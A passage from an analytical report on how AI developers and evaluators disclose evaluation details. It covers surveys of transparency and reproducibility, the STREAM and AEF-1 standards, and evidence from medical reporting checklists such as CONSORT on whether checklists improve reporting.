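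The check is a crude test of whether a result can be rerun. The outside evaluator's record in the invented case would fail because the provider fixed the temperature and didn't publish it, even though the record includes the full prompt, the harness commit and a file of all 500 answers. A record that gave only the temperature and length limit would pass. The database also includes scores that contributors copied from leaderboards, and the original papers may give settings that are missing from the database. The share of results that nobody could rerun is probably lower than 96.5%, though nobody has measured it.

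Wan and colleagues used a stricter test on a much smaller sample and still found a large gap. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to reproduce them. Four companies published risk evaluations when they released their models, and only IBM's were reproducible.

Reed and colleagues did the closest reading, examining the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM lists 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best test reached 11 of 23 and Google's reached 5 of 19.

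Together, the three companies did much better. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of them, and eight of these were fully met. All three used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Only Google gave confidence intervals, and it was the only one that left out scores for human experts. Each company could improve its reports by copying what the others already do. None of them even partly met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

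The virology test also shows how an omitted detail can mislead readers. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. After OpenAI's report, SecureBio published its recommended format, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI named the format it used, but readers couldn't tell that it was easier or that it might hide an improvement in a dangerous ability.

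Leaving out human scores can mislead readers in a similar way. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Their comparison is imperfect because one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

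### Documentation of the benchmarks

Reuel and colleagues also counted how many of 28 fields describing a benchmark and its results were filled in. The median was three fields, or 10.7%. This is a poor guide to how well benchmark authors document their work, because many of the fields come from cards that software generates from a benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with scores for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%. Since the median benchmark has no card, the figure mostly reflects how many cards the project has generated. Cards for another 107 benchmarks would bring coverage to just over half the collection and could raise the median several times over, even if benchmark authors documented nothing more.

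### How often a second organisation reports a score

Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party, usually someone other than the developer. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. OpenAI reported 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5. The lack of second measurements is therefore a bigger problem than unchecked marketing claims.

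Where organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of the 181 groups of scores (51.9%) differed by more than the 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues also report a divergence in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs that several parties had reported. This much lower figure includes pairs with no shared metric on which the parties could disagree. Most of the 900 are of this kind, because the 181 groups can cover at most 181 pairs. The 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores differ, but it comes from a small and possibly unusual set of tests.

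Some of the disagreements may arise because different models were recorded under the same name. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the database lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to the evaluator Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones.

### Versions, parent models and training data

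Wan and colleagues report the most about provenance. All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but six had no public rules for numbering and retiring versions. Seven named the models they had built their own from. Eight earned no points on any of five questions about their training data, such as its size or mix of languages.

None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions. In the 2024 survey by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, nine of 30 models met a similar criterion. The later result suggests that contamination statements remain rare among the best-known models, but it doesn't prove a decline, since the two samples contain different models.

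### Access, funding and review

The biggest omissions in the reports that Staufer and colleagues read concerned the evaluators themselves. The average scores out of 2 were:

| Feature | Average |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
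| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity: selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| All nine features | 0.86 |

Seven of the 20 reports gave some information about access, time or computing resources, but none gave enough for full marks. Only three earned any marks for integrity, mostly for describing contracts with the people who took the tests as a human baseline. None of the 20 gave conditions under which its findings would expire.

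Outside evaluators did somewhat better than developers. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes averaged 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the 13 from developers. But all seven scored zero on integrity because they did not disclose how the evaluators got the work or who paid for it, even though these are the organisations whose value depends most on their independence. Scores also varied within a single company, with Google DeepMind's four documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

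Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and only two did so for access. AEF-1, which calls for both, appeared later in 2025, so the 20 reports fairly represent practice only before its release.

### What the surveys cannot measure

All four surveys measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. Details missing from public reports may still be known outside the company, because several developers share them privately with government institutes.

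The surveys also miss information that companies have published. For six companies that didn't submit their own information, Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent search public documents. On average, for each company, the agent found information that the people had overlooked on 13 of the 100 items and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that only experts could rule out. When the team sent all 13 companies their draft scores, the replies raised the average score by 9.7 points. Some of the increase came from new disclosures, but a survey without this step could easily understate a company's openness.

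Automatic extraction on the scale of Reuel and colleagues has no such step for each entry. The software that writes benchmark cards checks that its statements are accurate but not that they cover everything important. Name matching can also create false disagreements by treating two benchmarks as one, or hide second measurements by splitting one benchmark in two.

The samples are also unrepresentative. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports then available, so the typical report was probably worse. Reuel and colleagues' database contains what people contributed or software could collect, and it overrepresents English-language tests and leading models. All four teams also scored against lists they had written or helped to write, and some researchers worked on more than one survey. Their agreement that reports omit too much is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among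 four independent studies. The finding about access and funding still seems secure, because a score of 0.15 out of 2 is so low that differences of judgement are unlikely to change the conclusion.

### Reporting checklists in medicine

Medical journals have used reporting checklists for about 30 years, so they offer the best evidence on whether such checklists work. The most influential is CONSORT, first published in 1996, which lists items to include in reports of randomised trials. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials.

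Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than reports in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. Three of the five concerned details that readers need in order to judge bias or chance:

| Detail reported adequately | Ratio, endorsing to other journals | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from those enrolling patients | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
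| How they chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |

If 30% of trials in other journals reported the first detail, the ratio implies that about 54% did in endorsing journals. That would be a large improvement, but nearly half of the reports would still lack the detail.

The review can't show that CONSORT caused the difference, because none of the evaluations assigned journals to endorse it at random. Journals that endorse a checklist may have stricter editors, and reporting may have improved everywhere over time. "Endorsement" could also mean no more than a sentence in the instructions to authors. Three of the review's authors disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT.

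A comparison over time has the same weakness. *Reporting Quality of Journal Abstracts for Surgical Randomized Controlled Trials* compared abstracts from before and after a version of CONSORT for abstracts came out in 2008. Abstracts from 2005–2007 adequately reported an average of 6.1 items, and those from 2014–2016 adequately reported 8.1. None of the later abstracts named the study's funding, so authors seem to have adopted the list selectively.

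### Randomised trials of checklists

Researchers have since randomly assigned manuscripts to test particular ways of using a checklist. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), the journal PLOS ONE asked some authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist for their animal studies. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023), journals emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items to look for. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), an expert compared each manuscript with eight CONSORT items and sent the authors specific requests.

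| Intervention | Manuscripts analysed | Usual practice | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors complete a checklist (Hair and colleagues) | 672 | None fully compliant | None fully compliant |
| Reviewers get a reminder, trial results (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 66.6% of items adequate | 69.3% |
| Reviewers get a reminder, trial plans (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 45.6% of items adequate | 46.1% |
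| An expert checks and requests changes (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 5.7 of 8 items adequate | 7.0 of 8 |

Full compliance was a very demanding target for the ARRIVE trial, but the results for individual parts of the checklist were hardly better. Only one of the 38 parts improved, the description of how the animals were kept, which rose from 52% of manuscripts to 74%. Authors had to state the page on which they covered each item, but nobody checked their answers against the manuscript. The reminders to reviewers had no clear effect either, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about eight percentage points for trial results and six for trial plans.

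Only the expert's check clearly improved reporting. After adjusting for differences at the start, Blanco and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.4 items out of eight (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.6). All 24 manuscripts had been submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist, yet before review they adequately reported fewer than five of the eight items on average. The trial was small, took place at one journal and relied on one expert, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits with the other trials, in which asking for information without checking the answers achieved little. Hair and colleagues also cite earlier, non-randomised research in which reporting improved after ten Nature journals made a different checklist mandatory.

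AI developers are harder to influence than medical researchers. A journal can refuse to publish an incomplete manuscript, but a developer announces its scores on its own website. The closest equivalents to a journal editor are conferences, leaderboards and sites such as Hugging Face, which could decline to display a score without certain fields, and regulators who can demand the information.

### Before-and-after evidence for AI

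The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest series of comparable measurements in AI. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

The rise is decent evidence that direct requests can produce disclosures. The 100 items were the same in both years, but in 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 items. However, the companies volunteered to take part, and some points were easy to earn, for instance by confirming that no human workers had created training data.

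The fall is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the list. Only nine items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were revised, split or merged. They deliberately made some items stricter. A company used to earn a point for clearly describing any several capabilities, and now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Part of the 17-point drop therefore reflects stricter items, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, had published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its 2024 model but did not publish them for its 2025 model.

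The researchers could have separated the two explanations by also scoring the 2025 disclosures on the old list, much as METR reran older models when it changed its tasks. Future editions will have the same problem unless they keep a core set of items unchanged.

A cleaner comparison is possible for STREAM, because the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored all predate the standard and can serve as a baseline. Someone could score the same companies' later reports in the same way, ideally together with reports on cybersecurity tests, which STREAM doesn't cover. If both kinds improved equally, little of the improvement could be attributed to the standard. EvalEval could go further with a small randomised trial, sending half of the developers in its database a list of their missing fields and comparing the two groups a few months later.

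### The burden on evaluators

Thorough reporting takes time that evaluators could spend on testing. Staufer and colleagues accept that thorough reporting may be hard for small organisations and urgent evaluations. In the trial by Blanco and colleagues, an expert took 87 minutes per manuscript to check eight items. At that pace, checking 23 STREAM criteria would take about four hours. That would add very little to an outside assessment costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it would be impossible to do for every score in a database of 100,000.

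Reuel and colleagues use automation to reduce the reporting burden. They argue that checklists duplicate work across teams and that evaluators have rarely adopted them, so their system draws on existing test logs, benchmark papers and model catalogues. Most fields are optional, and a partly complete record is still usable. Automation works best for the result record, because the harness already logs the settings, its own version and every answer, so an evaluator can fill in most of the record by exporting the log.

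Logs are much less useful for assurance, because they don't record the evaluator's donors, the requests that a developer refused or the terms of a confidentiality agreement. Someone has to write these down. The entries are short, though, and many stay the same from one evaluation to the next, so an organisation could keep one dated statement of its funding and ownership and link every report to it.

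The drawback of optional fields is that people leave them blank. The database has one where developers can say whether a model or benchmark is still in use, and another for a link to a plan registered before the test. In June 2026 both were empty for every entry. The site was new, so this may improve, but it suggests that the most informative fields shouldn't depend on goodwill. A better compromise would be to require a few fields and leave the rest optional. For new results, the required fields should include the test version, the model version, the settings, the run date, the number of questions and who paid.

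### Box-ticking and rigid templates

A checklist can also produce answers that satisfy the form but tell readers nothing, as the medical trials show. EvalEval's site may encourage such answers by giving each model a badge with a percentage, such as "36%, 14 / 39 reported". EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* tells companies to treat a low number as "a backlog, not a verdict", and promises that reporting more will improve their pages. A developer who wants a higher percentage has reason to start with whatever is easiest to disclose, which may not be what readers most need.

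The same guide describes a missing detail as a claim the developer deliberately did not make. That is unfair to evaluators who don't know the answer, and to those whose settings got lost on the way into the database. A record should distinguish "unknown", "withheld" and "not entered". Wan and colleagues handle one of these cases well by letting a company earn the point if it admits that a supplier holds the missing information and names the supplier.

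Occasional checks would reduce box-ticking more than extra fields would. A reviewer could pick a few records at random, compare them with the logs and publish the errors. Per-item files make such checks much easier because software can recompute the score. STREAM also guards against empty answers by describing what each criterion requires for partial and full credit, although Reed and colleagues say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

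A fixed template may also suit some evaluations badly. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks but not attempts to break safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people. Under STREAM, companies are also asked to state what evidence would overturn a conclusion, which could push them towards rigid thresholds when they would rather weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues reply that a company can publish an indicative set of results in advance without binding itself to them. Every Eval Ever has open slots for additional details about unusual tests. Software can't reliably compare what different evaluators put there, so details that turn out to be widely useful should later get their own fields.

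### Companies that publish less

The most serious objection is that strict standards could discourage companies from taking part. Fourteen companies submitted reports to the transparency index in 2024 but only seven did in 2025, although the researchers had contacted more companies. Of those left out in 2025, two never replied and seven declined. One said that it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company selling to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. The second reason is weak because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

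These figures don't show that the stricter list caused the withdrawals. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and publishing information about risks can expose them to liability. Competition has also intensified. But a company that expects a low score gains something by not participating, particularly if its absence attracts less attention than a poor result.

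Researchers can reduce that gain by scoring companies without their help. Wan and colleagues scored six companies this way, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and EvalEval's site shows every model's missing fields whether or not the developer takes part. Standards can also make disclosure less risky. Under STREAM, a company that withholds a detail for security reasons can still get credit if an outside party confirms that the detail exists and is adequate. For private tests, Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example question with any dangerous parts removed, which would give rivals little information and add little to future training data.

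### Who uses the new schemas

Adoption is at an early stage. Every Eval Ever has the most visible activity, with results from 30 organisations in the database that Reuel and colleagues analysed. That count overstates adoption because it includes organisations whose leaderboards the project copied. Reuel and colleagues also report work to integrate it with Hugging Face, where several of them are based, and discussions with government bodies including AISI.

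Drupal, a project that makes free software for building websites, is one adopter from outside AI research. Its *Cross-project result envelope tracking* records the decision to use version 0.2.2 of the schema to share results among its AI testing tools. The developers first planned a separate block for their own data, but they moved the data into the slots for additional details because the schema rejects unknown fields at the top level. A trial version works end to end, but the converters for individual tools were unfinished when the project described its plan.

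Most known users of AEF-1 are evaluators who helped to write it, such as SecureBio. This is normal for a new standard, but it makes early adoption weak evidence of wider demand. Stronger evidence would be a leading developer releasing a new model with its scores in a shared format that includes the settings, the checkpoint and the number of runs.
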